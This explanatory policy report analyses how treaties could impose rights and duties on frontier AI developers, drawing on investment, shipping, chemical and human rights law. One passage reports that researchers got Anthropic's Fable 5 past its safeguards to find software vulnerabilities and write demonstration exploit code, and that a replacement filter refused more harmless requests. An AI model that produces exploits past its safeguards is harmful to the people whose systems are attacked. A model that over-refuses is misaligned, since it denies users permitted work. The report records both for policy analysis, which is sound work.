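# International treaties on frontier AI developers: rights, duties and enforcement

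## How a treaty reaches a private company

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. As of early December 2026, states appear to have written no treaty specifically for such companies. But they have long made treaties about other powerful businesses, including foreign investors, shipowners, chemical manufacturers and mining firms. Those treaties suggest what rights and duties an AI agreement might give developers, and who could enforce them.

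A treaty is a written agreement under international law between states, or between states and organisations of states such as the European Union. *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* draws on a database that uses a similar definition, covering 2,280 environmental treaties that are binding under international law and involve at least two states each. A state or organisation that has accepted a treaty's obligations is a party to it, and everyone else is a non-party.

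Companies, even large ones, are normally not parties to treaties. In 1952 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that an Iranian oil concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation. Iran had signed the concession in 1933 with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, a forerunner of BP, and nationalised the industry in 1951. Britain had argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments, since the League of Nations had helped to broker it.

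States have practical reasons not to let companies become parties to treaties. A party has a say in amendments and can usually withdraw, and few governments want companies to have those powers. A company can also dissolve, sell its assets or move its seat abroad.

### Four routes to a company

A treaty most often reaches a private company through the company's home state, where it has its legal seat or main operations. That state joins the treaty and then passes a law that binds the company. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, have passed laws requiring private chemical plants to admit international inspectors. The second step is the weak point. *Improving the role of global conservation treaties in addressing contemporary threats*, a study of treaties that protect lions, lists several ways it fails: corruption, national laws that people do not know about, and laws that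 nobody enforces. If the home state never joins the treaty, the treaty cannot bind the company by this route.

States can also use a treaty to give companies rights that they can claim themselves. If a government seizes a foreign firm's factory, an investment treaty may let the firm sue that government before private arbitrators (investor-state arbitration) without asking its home state for help. *Triangular Treaties* (Roberts, 2015), an article on who owns the rights in investment treaties, reports that states had signed more than 3,000 of them.

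A treaty can also place duties directly on a company, though many lawyers assume that this never happens. According to Polackova Van der Ploeg's *Investor Obligations* (2024), certain recent investment treaties, some of them in force, oblige investors to respect human rights or protect the environment. An investor that breaks such a duty is itself responsible under international law, regardless of national law.

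Finally, an international body can sign a contract directly with the company instead of using a treaty. Several drug makers have promised the World Health Organization (WHO) a share of their vaccines in a future influenza pandemic, in return for access to virus samples. Such a contract binds only a company that chooses to sign, so the international body must have something to offer that the company wants.

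### What a state answers for

If no treaty mentions a company, its home state is generally not responsible for serious harm the company causes abroad. Under the rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies that exercise its public powers, and of private actors that it instructs, directs or controls. It is also responsible for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. An ordinary company acting on its own account fits none of these descriptions.

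The state owes due diligence, which means it must take reasonable measures to stop private actors under its authority from causing serious harm to others, but need not guarantee success. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, an international tribunal described this as a duty to make best efforts. OEIGWG, the working group of states that conducts the UN talks on business and human rights, set out the first plan for a treaty in *Elements for the Draft Legally Binding Instrument on Transnational Corporations* (2017). Under that plan, a state becomes responsible for private acts if it fails to act with due diligence to prevent abuses, or to investigate and punish acts of violence.

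The classic example is a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1941 arbitrators held that Canada had to ensure that the smelter's conduct conformed to Canada's own obligations, and they set controls on its emissions. They could do so only because Canada had agreed to arbitrate. The ICJ has since applied similar reasoning to the climate. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, summarised its 2025 opinion as requiring governments to prevent significant harm to the climate, "including by regulating businesses", according to Dawn's *UN laments ‘meagre’ results at COP30 summit* (2025).

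Even without an AI treaty, a frontier developer's home state has a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm to other states. The extent of this duty is hard to determine because it depends on how grave and foreseeable the danger is, and governments have no settled view of either for the most capable AI models. If a state took reasonable measures and harm occurs anyway, it owes nothing, and victims must seek compensation from the company. A treaty could help by listing the required measures, so that a court or inspector could check whether the state had taken them.

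"Due diligence" has a second meaning. In business, human rights due diligence is a company's internal process for finding and reducing the harm it does. A treaty can require states to make companies run such a process, in which case both kinds of due diligence apply.

### Rights without matching duties

Critics often complain that international law gives companies rights without duties. The complaint can mean three things, and they call for different remedies.

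As a matter of logic, a right in the strict sense always comes with a duty on someone else. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued this in the 1910s, when he showed that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations and separated out the strict kind, the claim-right. If a company has a claim to compensation for its seized factory, some government has a duty to pay, because the claim and the duty are the same relation described from each party's side.

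Most critics object that the company that holds the right owes nothing in return. They have a good case, because older investment treaties consist almost entirely of promises by the state that receives the investment. Polackova Van der Ploeg traces this to the treaties' original purpose, which was to protect property that companies from Western capital-exporting states owned abroad, and adds that business associations worked hard to keep duties on companies out of the treaties.

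The third complaint is that a treaty may give both states and companies duties but let only companies bring claims before a tribunal. Candelaria Araoz, an Argentine lawyer who follows the UN talks for civil society groups, told the news agency EFE that companies can sue states but that no mechanism works in the other direction (Saco, *Voces latinoamericanas reclaman tratado internacional contra abusos de las transnacionales*). This is slightly overstated, since a state can fine or prosecute a company in its own courts, though those courts are of limited use when the company's money and managers are elsewhere.

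A frontier developer's duties under a treaty would match its rights if it took on those duties in exchange for the rights, and if others had a procedure for enforcing the duties about as easily as the developer could enforce its rights.

Whether states can take back a company's treaty rights depends partly on who owns those rights. Roberts describes three theories of ownership for investment treaties. On the first, the rights belong to the home state, and the company enforces them for convenience. On the second, the company owns the right to sue, but the promises are still owed to its home state. On the third, the company owns the right to sue and the promises are owed to it. The choice of theory affects, for instance, whether the home state may settle a claim without the company's consent, and whether the two states may end the treaty at once and leave the company with nothing. Roberts thinks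 the three theories overlook that a right can exist and still be subject to the states' power to limit it. Hohfeld similarly distinguished having a claim from being immune from losing it. Most investment treaties don't address the point. Governments that offered AI developers a treaty right, such as access to a market, would do well to specify whether and how they can withdraw it.

### Twelve years of talks on a business treaty

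If the problem is that companies lack duties, a treaty could impose them. The UN has been trying to write such a treaty since 2014.

The talks began after the adoption of a voluntary text, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, which assign states a "duty" to protect human rights and companies a "responsibility" to respect them. Polackova Van der Ploeg explains that the drafters chose "responsibility" to avoid the dispute over binding duties for companies, which had stalled earlier projects. The Principles won wide support and inspired binding national laws, including a German one in 2021, but corporate behaviour has changed less. Citing OECD figures, Türk told a UN forum on 23 November 2026 that about 70% of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct but only 10% commit to repairing the harm they may do, according to ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la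 ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026). He was still calling for a binding treaty.

In June 2014, on a proposal from Ecuador and South Africa, the UN Human Rights Council set up the working group (OEIGWG) with a mandate to "regulate, in international human rights law, the activities of transnational corporations" and other businesses. OEIGWG's 2017 plan followed this mandate literally, with a section on the obligations of companies as well as one on the obligations of states. Under the plan, companies "shall" respect internationally recognised human rights throughout their supply chains, prevent harm, provide redress when a legitimate process decides they must, and refrain from activities that would undermine the rule of law.

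Business groups objected within weeks. In *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2017), the International Chamber of Commerce and three other associations called the plan a big step backwards that put the consensus behind the Guiding Principles at risk.

The first full draft, *Legally Binding Instrument to Regulate, in International Human Rights Law*, followed in July 2018 without the section on companies' obligations. Article 9 instead provides that states "shall ensure in their domestic legislation" that companies with transnational activities carry out due diligence. Article 10 likewise requires states to make companies liable through national law. Article 10(6) keeps a trace of the earlier approach. Without mentioning any state, it provides that persons with transnational business activities "shall be liable" for harm from human rights violations in their operations, for example where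 they controlled the operation or should have foreseen the risk. The order of events is consistent with the business groups' protest having caused the change, but the two texts don't establish that it did.

The change perhaps matters little for a company whose home state joins the treaty and legislates properly, since the company would face much the same duties in the same national courts. It matters more where the home state legislates weakly or not at all, because a direct duty would still exist, although somebody would need a court in which to invoke it. The 2018 draft would have let victims sue where the harm was done or where the company was domiciled, and a subsidiary or branch was enough for domicile. It would also have covered AI developers without naming them, because its definition of transnational business includes for-profit activity "by electronic means" with effects in two or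 more countries.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists four more drafts between 2019 and 2023. In October 2025, delegates were still negotiating article by article at a session attended by 63 states, according to CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). At the twelfth session, in October 2026, states unanimously accepted the Ecuadorian chair's plan for a new draft, three rounds of consultation and another session in October 2027, as reported by Rusca (2026) in *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales*. Campaigners also want an international tribunal for companies. By their own account, Cuba and Palestine support the idea, but states have not agreed to it.

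According to taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, states still disagree on basic questions, including whether investment protection should outrank the new treaty, whether victims may sue in a company's home country, and whether environmental harm counts. They also disagree on which companies to cover. South Africa, Cuba, China, Pakistan and the Gulf states want rules for transnational companies only. China and the Gulf states want this limit to shield their state-owned firms. The EU, Britain and Brazil, among others, want rules for every company. The United States has left the talks. An observer from the Global Policy Forum Europe told the newspaper that the EU attends and makes statements but does not formally negotiate. A European Commission spokesman called the EU's participation constructive.

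The UN talks suggest that a treaty placing duties directly on AI developers would be hard to agree, more for political reasons than legal ones. Some investment treaties already bind investors, so states can impose such duties when they want to. In the UN talks, the states that are home to most of the large companies have mostly not wanted to. Saco reports their argument that a strong treaty is unnecessary because voluntary principles already exist. The national laws that grew out of those principles lend the argument some support, but they don't help people harmed by a company whose home state has passed no such law.

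### How to tell whether a treaty worked

A treaty can fail in several ways. The states that matter may not join, or may later leave. The parties may not do what they promised. Even if they do, the treaty may not achieve its aim, such as reducing smoking or the number of weapons. The business and human rights treaty has not reached the first of these stages, because there is not yet a treaty for states to join.

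A treaty can do well on the first two tests and still fail the third. Many states may join it and comply perfectly because it requires nothing they were not already doing. A policy's success also does not show that a treaty succeeded, since some countries would have adopted the policy anyway, including taxes on cigarettes. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* makes this distinction for smoking: many tobacco control measures work well at the national level, but that does not establish that the decision to adopt a treaty reduced consumption.

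The broadest evidence on the third test is a 2022 review in *PNAS* by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They gathered more than 200 studies of treaty effects, in fields from trade to human rights, and pooled the stronger ones statistically. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, the review found that treaties have often fallen short of their intended outcomes, except in trade and finance. Treaties that did work seem to have done so more through socialisation, as governments took on new norms, than through long legal processes. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within the drafters' control that looked able to improve treaties outside trade and finance.

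An agreement on frontier AI would probably be a safety or security treaty, so on this evidence its drafters should worry about enforcement first. In the published protocol for a similar review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, enforcement includes legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming". A government might accept the last while refusing the other two. In an earlier analysis, summarised in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen asked for more than enforcement. They held that a global health treaty with social aims needs incentives that match the parties' own interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise its absence, and well-resourced groups that push for it. The WHO's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad shows that an agreement without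 these can have little effect. Four years after its adoption, most of the informants questioned in four rich countries reported no significant change in policy or regulation because of it.

The 2022 review has limits that matter for AI. States choose which treaties to join, and a government that already plans to cut pollution is more likely to sign a pollution treaty, so a simple comparison of members with non-members can overstate the treaty's effect. It can also understate the effect if the countries with the worst problem join first in the hope of getting help. Better study designs reduce these biases but don't remove them. The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness, because states may agree to strong enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply. Trade treaties may look effective partly because trade is easy to measure, and because governments that break their promises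 can lose access to markets they value. Most of the treaties covered by the review bind governments on matters that governments control, and much less of the evidence concerns treaties whose success depends on what a few private companies do.

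## How frontier AI developers differ from the parties treaties usually bind

A treaty on frontier AI would depend on the conduct of a handful of private companies that have some of the reach of a state but are legally ordinary businesses. They also differ from the chemical makers, shipowners and mining firms that earlier treaties covered, in ways that affect how a treaty should be drafted.

### Developers and states

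António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). There is some truth to this, since a frontier developer can outspend most governments, knows things about its models that no government knows, and decides who may use them.

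A frontier AI developer lacks most of what makes a state hard to bind. It has no territory, so its data centres stand on land that a government controls and use power grids that a government regulates. It can close a customer's account, but it has no legal power to tax or imprison anyone. It also lacks a state's immunity. One country's courts generally can't try another state for its sovereign acts, and even a creditor who wins a judgment against a state struggles to seize its property. A court with jurisdiction over a company can fine it, order it to stop, and take its assets.

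A developer is easier to bind than a state, if the state with authority over it wants to bind it. Developers have knowledge that governments need, so the comparison with states is a reason to consult them when drafting a treaty, but a poor reason to make them parties to it.

### Few companies, in very few home states

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates the compute used by five of the top developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

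All five are American or, like Google's London-based DeepMind, have an American parent. Their nearest rivals are Chinese. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

An AI treaty could cover nearly all frontier training with just two members, the United States and China, while treaties on other industries have had to cover many more countries. Private chemical plants operate in dozens of countries, and a shipowner can register a vessel in Panama or Liberia without living in either. Shipping treaties often enter into force only when states with a set share of the world's tonnage have joined, because owners could otherwise move to the flags of non-parties. An AI treaty without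 the United States would cover none of the five companies above. Either government can therefore demand major concessions for joining, and other states can't make up for its absence, however many of them join.

There are also few enough frontier developers that an inspectorate could visit each one every year, which no inspectorate could do for every ship or chemical plant.

### Four kinds of company

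"AI company" can mean at least four businesses, and each controls something different.

| Kind of company | Examples | What it controls | What a duty on it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) | Who can buy new chips | Chips already sold, and what their owners run on them |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Who can rent its computers | Developers that use their own data centres |
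| Model developer | OpenAI, Anthropic | How it trains, tests and offers a model | Other people's copies of the weights |
| Publisher of open weights | Moonshot AI, Mistral | Whether to release the weights at all | What people do with the model after downloading it |

A treaty that limited or counted compute would have to cover both the developers that use the hardware and the companies that own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. If a treaty required OpenAI to report its training runs, that alone would not give inspectors access to Microsoft's buildings, and a count of Microsoft's chips would not show what OpenAI does with them. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for serving customers, so a treaty meant to restrict only training would have to distinguish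 between the two.

Mining treaties rarely have this problem, because the company that holds the licence usually runs the mine or hires the contractor. Shipping comes closer, because one company may own a tanker, another charter it and a third own the oil.

Some firms fall into several rows of the table. Google designs its own chips, rents out computers, develops frontier models and publishes the weights of smaller ones. It holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and Google in AI models while renting computing capacity to both. Firms can also move between rows. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Attaching treaty duties to activities, such as training a model above a certain size or renting out a certain number of chips,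 would be safer than sorting companies into types.

American lawmakers have already had to choose which parties in AI development to regulate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI rules, finds that recent laws in California and New York place duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would also have covered compute providers and auditors, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

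Duties on the five developers would not cover most of the world's AI compute. Together they used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, or roughly 36% of the world total of about 17 million published by Stanford HAI. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the aim is to know where the chips are, it would be better to place the duty on the owners.

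### Weights that nobody can recall

Port authorities can detain a tanker and inspectors can seal a chemical plant, but the weights of an AI model are a file. Once someone steals the file or the developer publishes it, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and ordering the developer to withdraw it will not stop them.

Duties that apply before release therefore matter more for AI than for shipping or mining. They would include testing a dangerous model before publishing its weights and guarding weights the developer does not plan to release. CSIS found security measures in nearly all of the nine frameworks it compared. Duties that apply after release have proved harder to pass. One of the most controversial provisions of S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and copies or modified versions of it. None of the newer bills in California,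 Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement.

Open weights also have a public value that treaty drafters might want to protect, because a foreign government can't switch off a model that users run on their own machines. But Matthias Hein, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, warned that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing open weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

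### What governments know, and how quickly it dates

Governments learn about frontier models mainly from the companies that make them, whereas an inspector at a chemical plant can take a sample and compare it with published chemistry. AI companies have also been publishing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to an analysis by Fudan University. Developers run safety tests, but they rarely report them using "a common, externally comparable set of benchmarks", according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by AI News.

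The US government has partly filled the gap with agreements to test models before release. CSIS lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as having signed them with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The agreements are voluntary and inform only the US government. Among the states, Illinois has made outside evaluation compulsory, but legislators in California and New York removed that requirement from their bills before passing them.

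Developers are sometimes surprised by their own models, so if a treaty only required them to file reports, those reports would omit whatever the developers had not noticed. The inspecting body would need to test the models itself and employ people who know how.

An AI treaty would also need to keep up with how fast developers grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The UN has spent more than two years on single drafts of its business and human rights treaty. A number in an AI treaty, such as the amount of compute that makes a model count as frontier, could be obsolete before enough states ratified the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the compute needed for a dangerous capability may also fall over time, so that more actors can reach it and any fixed threshold catches fewer of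 them.

Older treaties offer a partial solution. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, keeps its lists of chemicals in an annex that parties can change by a quicker procedure than a full amendment. EU law on AI goes further by letting regulators designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. States may hesitate to give an international body that power, because they would be agreeing in advance to rules they have not seen.

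### Money, and governments as customers

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Most of the world's governments spend less than that in total. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round. That valuation reflects investors' expectations, not money the company can spend. Across the industry, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

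A fixed fine or a cap on compensation designed for a shipowner would be too small to matter to companies of this size, so penalties would have to scale with turnover or spending. The companies could also hire away an inspectorate's best staff. But a company that spends this much constantly needs customers and investors, so losing access to a major market might worry it more than any fine.

Governments are among those customers. In June 2026 the US government was one of about 200 organisations with access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, according to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026). Yet the Pentagon had moved in March to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract renegotiation failed, and Anthropic was suing over it.

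A government that relies on a model for cyber defence has a reason to regulate the model's maker leniently and to keep foreign inspectors out. Shipping treaties commonly deal with a similar conflict by exempting warships, which works because warships and tankers are different vessels. Anthropic's public model and its restricted one are the same model with different safeguards, so an exemption for government use could easily cover the model the treaty was meant to control.

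### What remains within reach of governments

AI's hardware supply chain suggests that AI could be easier to govern than oil or chemicals, as Koopmanschap and Barten set out, although the differences discussed so far suggest the opposite. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. This gives states a narrower point of control than any treaty on ships or chemicals has had. They could monitor every new AI chip from the factory onwards or, in the worst case, halt production.

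China has not yet found a way around it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory. But some chips still get past the controls, and trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts in total at the end of 2025. Smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings. Epoch AI had traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres, built from public sources, accounted for only 15% of the chips. Inspectors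 with legal access would locate more, though anyone hiding chips would try to evade them.

Andrea Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, argues in Persuasion that this makes a ban enforceable, but only for a limited time, because chips and algorithms are improving. Koopmanschap and Barten, who also work for a group concerned with extinction risk, reach the compatible conclusion that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Both arguments favour controlling hardware early. They concern what is technically possible, and *How to Catch a GPU* expressly leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. One such obstacle is that few states recognise Taiwan, which is shut out of most treaties. An agreement that relied on TSMC would need another way to bind Taiwan, such as the "separate customs territory"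 status under which it joined the World Trade Organization.

### The June 2026 suspension

Governments can also give a company an order. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, a letter from the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

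The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. The company also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refused more harmless requests.

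The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. At the same time, and possibly in exchange, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and compute for its testing. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. It said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

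The US government stopped one of the world's most valuable private companies from offering its main new product within hours, without a treaty or a new law. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to a model. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and that this order did not meet that standard.

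The episode affects the home state's duty of due diligence, because what counts as a reasonable measure depends partly on what the state can do. After June 2026 the United States would find it hard to argue that it can't stop an American developer from offering a dangerous model.

The government's power had limits. The order worked because Anthropic and its cloud partners still controlled the weights, and it did nothing about Kimi K2.7. The government could act quickly, but that was of limited use without independent knowledge of when to act. It learned of the problem from Amazon, and if Anthropic's tests are right, it shut down a model that added little to the danger.

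Other governments had no say. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reports, but he had no treaty to invoke. Some European researchers concluded that Europe must build its own frontier models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought it could not, and argued for securing access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. An EU action plan published on 7 July acknowledged that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the Union (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

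Smaller states have even less to bargain with, and they may want the power to cut off a model rather than a guarantee of access to it. Asked at the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She wanted the power to stop using a model to be a condition of the sale. A state can write that condition into its own contracts and laws. A guarantee of continued access, which the Europeans lacked in June, is harder to get because it would have to come from Washington.

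## Investment treaties: rights that companies enforce against states

If Barbados had the "kill switch" that Mottley wants and used it against a developer that had built a data centre there, the developer might be able to make Barbados pay compensation. Investment treaties let foreign companies bring such claims without help from any government. Few other treaties give companies rights that are so easy to enforce, and most investment treaties impose no duties on companies in return.

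### How a claim works

A company's claim rests on promises that its home state and its market state made about how each would treat the other's investors. The market state is the country where the company invests, which investment lawyers call the host state.

Nearly all older treaties promise compensation for expropriation. This covers both outright seizure and "indirect" expropriation, where the company keeps its property on paper but a government measure destroys most of its value. The treaties also promise "fair and equitable treatment". The phrase has no settled meaning, and arbitrators have read it as forbidding arbitrary decisions, unfair procedures and the breaking of assurances that an investor relied on. Many treaties add a promise to treat foreign companies no worse than local ones. Some contain an "umbrella clause", under which a state that breaks its contract with an investor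 may also break the treaty.

The company can bring a claim without having a contract with the state. Each state makes a standing offer, as Roberts describes it, to arbitrate with any investor from the other state, and a company accepts by filing a claim. The company usually doesn't have to try the local courts first (Mehranvar and Johnson 2022, *Missing Masters*).

The two sides then set up a tribunal, usually under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the centre or the two arbitrators choose a president. Arbitrators often act as lawyers or experts in other cases, which critics consider a conflict of interest.

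If the company wins, the tribunal normally orders the state to pay compensation. Neither side can appeal. An ICSID committee can annul an award on a few grounds, such as corruption of an arbitrator, but it can't correct an ordinary mistake of law.

If a state refuses to pay an award, the company can ask courts in other countries to enforce it. Under the ICSID Convention of 1965, every member's courts must enforce the money part of an ICSID award as if it were their own final judgment. For awards made outside ICSID, companies rely on the New York Convention of 1958, which lets courts refuse enforcement for a short list of reasons, including conflict with local public policy. Neither convention removes a state's immunity from seizure, which protects property such as embassies and warships, so the company must find property that the state uses commercially. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman,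 won a little over $2 million in 1998 after Russia took over the premises of his security firm in St Petersburg. He spent more than a decade collecting it, largely by forcing the sale of Russian state property in Germany and Sweden.

### Who sues and who wins

States had signed 3,369 investment treaties by the end of 2025, and at least 2,661 were in force, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Investors had brought 1,463 known cases under these treaties, against 137 countries and the European Union. The true number is higher because the parties keep some cases secret. UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) reports that investors brought more than 400 of the known cases in 2020 or later. In 2025 they brought 56, about 80% of them against developing countries.

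Tribunals decided 38% of concluded cases for the state and awarded money to the investor in 29%. The parties settled 17%, and 13% ended without a decision. In the remaining 3%, the tribunal found a breach but awarded nothing.

States win more often than they lose, but a state that wins merely owes nothing and may recover some of its legal costs. Investors who won between 2015 and 2024 received $230 million on average, before interest, according to UNCTAD's *Energy supply and extractives* (2025). Most settlements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many included a payment.

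A company with enough bargaining power can also get a right to arbitrate without a treaty, by writing it into a contract with the government. Such contracts were the basis for 8% of ICSID's new cases in the year to June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026). An AI developer negotiating with a government over a large data centre could ask for this right.

### Philip Morris against Australia and Uruguay

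The tobacco company Philip Morris used investment treaties to challenge public health laws in two countries. It lost both cases, for quite different reasons.

In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain cigarette packs without logos. Philip Morris International reorganised in 2011 so that a Hong Kong company owned its Australian subsidiaries, which gave it access to a 1993 treaty between Hong Kong and Australia (Tobacco Control Laws, *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia*). On 21 November 2011, the day Australia enacted the law, the Hong Kong company served its notice of arbitration, claiming that Australia had expropriated its intellectual property (IISD, *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights*). Philip Morris and other tobacco companies also sued in Australia's High Court, which rejected their challenge in 2012 (Dorsey, *Philip Morris Asia Ltd HK v Commonwealth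 Australia*, 2016).

The tribunal dismissed the case in December 2015. It found that the company had reorganised mainly, and perhaps only, to gain treaty protection for a dispute it could already foresee, and that this was an abuse of rights. It never decided whether plain packaging broke the treaty. Australia had spent roughly A$24 million on lawyers and arbitration, and recovered only about half of that under a later ruling on costs.

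Philip Morris challenged two Uruguayan tobacco rules under a 1988 treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland, where two of its subsidiaries had their seat. One rule allowed only one variety of each cigarette brand, so Marlboro Red could stay on sale but Marlboro Gold could not. The other required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of the pack. According to ICSID's *Award* (2016), the company asked the tribunal to order Uruguay to withdraw the rules or, failing that, to pay at least $22.3 million plus interest.

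Unusually, this treaty required an investor to go to the local courts first and wait 18 months for a judgment, so that those courts had the first chance to decide. Philip Morris filed in Uruguay's courts but started the arbitration before the 18 months were up. The requirement had little practical force, because the tribunal let the case continue. It reasoned that the period had expired by the time it ruled and that making the company start again would only waste money.

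On expropriation, the tribunal held that it had to look at the company's Uruguayan business as a whole. Philip Morris had stopped selling seven of its thirteen varieties, but the business was still profitable, and the company's own experts argued only that it would have been more profitable without the rules. The tribunal also gave a broader reason, the police powers doctrine. Under this rule of customary international law, a state that regulates in good faith and without discrimination to protect public health doesn't owe compensation for the resulting losses. The treaty's expropriation clause did not mention the doctrine, but the tribunal held that it applied anyway.

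The tribunal also rejected the claim of unfair treatment. It held that arbitrators should defer to governments on public health, and that a tobacco company could only have expected regulation to become stricter. Gary Born, the arbitrator Philip Morris had appointed, agreed with almost all of this in his *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2016). But according to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018), he considered the single-variety rule arbitrary, partly because the WHO's tobacco convention did not call for it.

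Philip Morris had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs and the tribunal's fees of about $1.5 million. Uruguay had spent $10.3 million, including its advances towards those fees, so winning still cost it more than $2 million. Together, the two sides spent more on the case than Philip Morris was claiming.

A company can gain from a case it loses if the case deters other governments. Uruguay told the tribunal that the threat of litigation had kept Paraguay, New Zealand and Costa Rica from adopting similar rules on brand varieties. Uruguay had an interest in saying so, but New Zealand did openly delay its plain packaging law while it waited for the result in Australia. It passed the law in 2016.

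### Counterclaims

A state can bring a counterclaim against the company in the same proceedings. The treaty's wording determines whether the tribunal may hear it, and many treaties refer only to disputes about the state's obligations. The state must also identify a duty that the company broke, and most investment treaties impose no duties on companies.

Argentina overcame the first obstacle but not the second. Urbaser, a Spanish company, held shares in a business with a concession to supply water and sewerage to part of Greater Buenos Aires. The province ended the concession after Argentina's financial crisis, and Urbaser brought a claim. Argentina replied that the business had violated the local population's human right to water by failing to make the investments it had promised.

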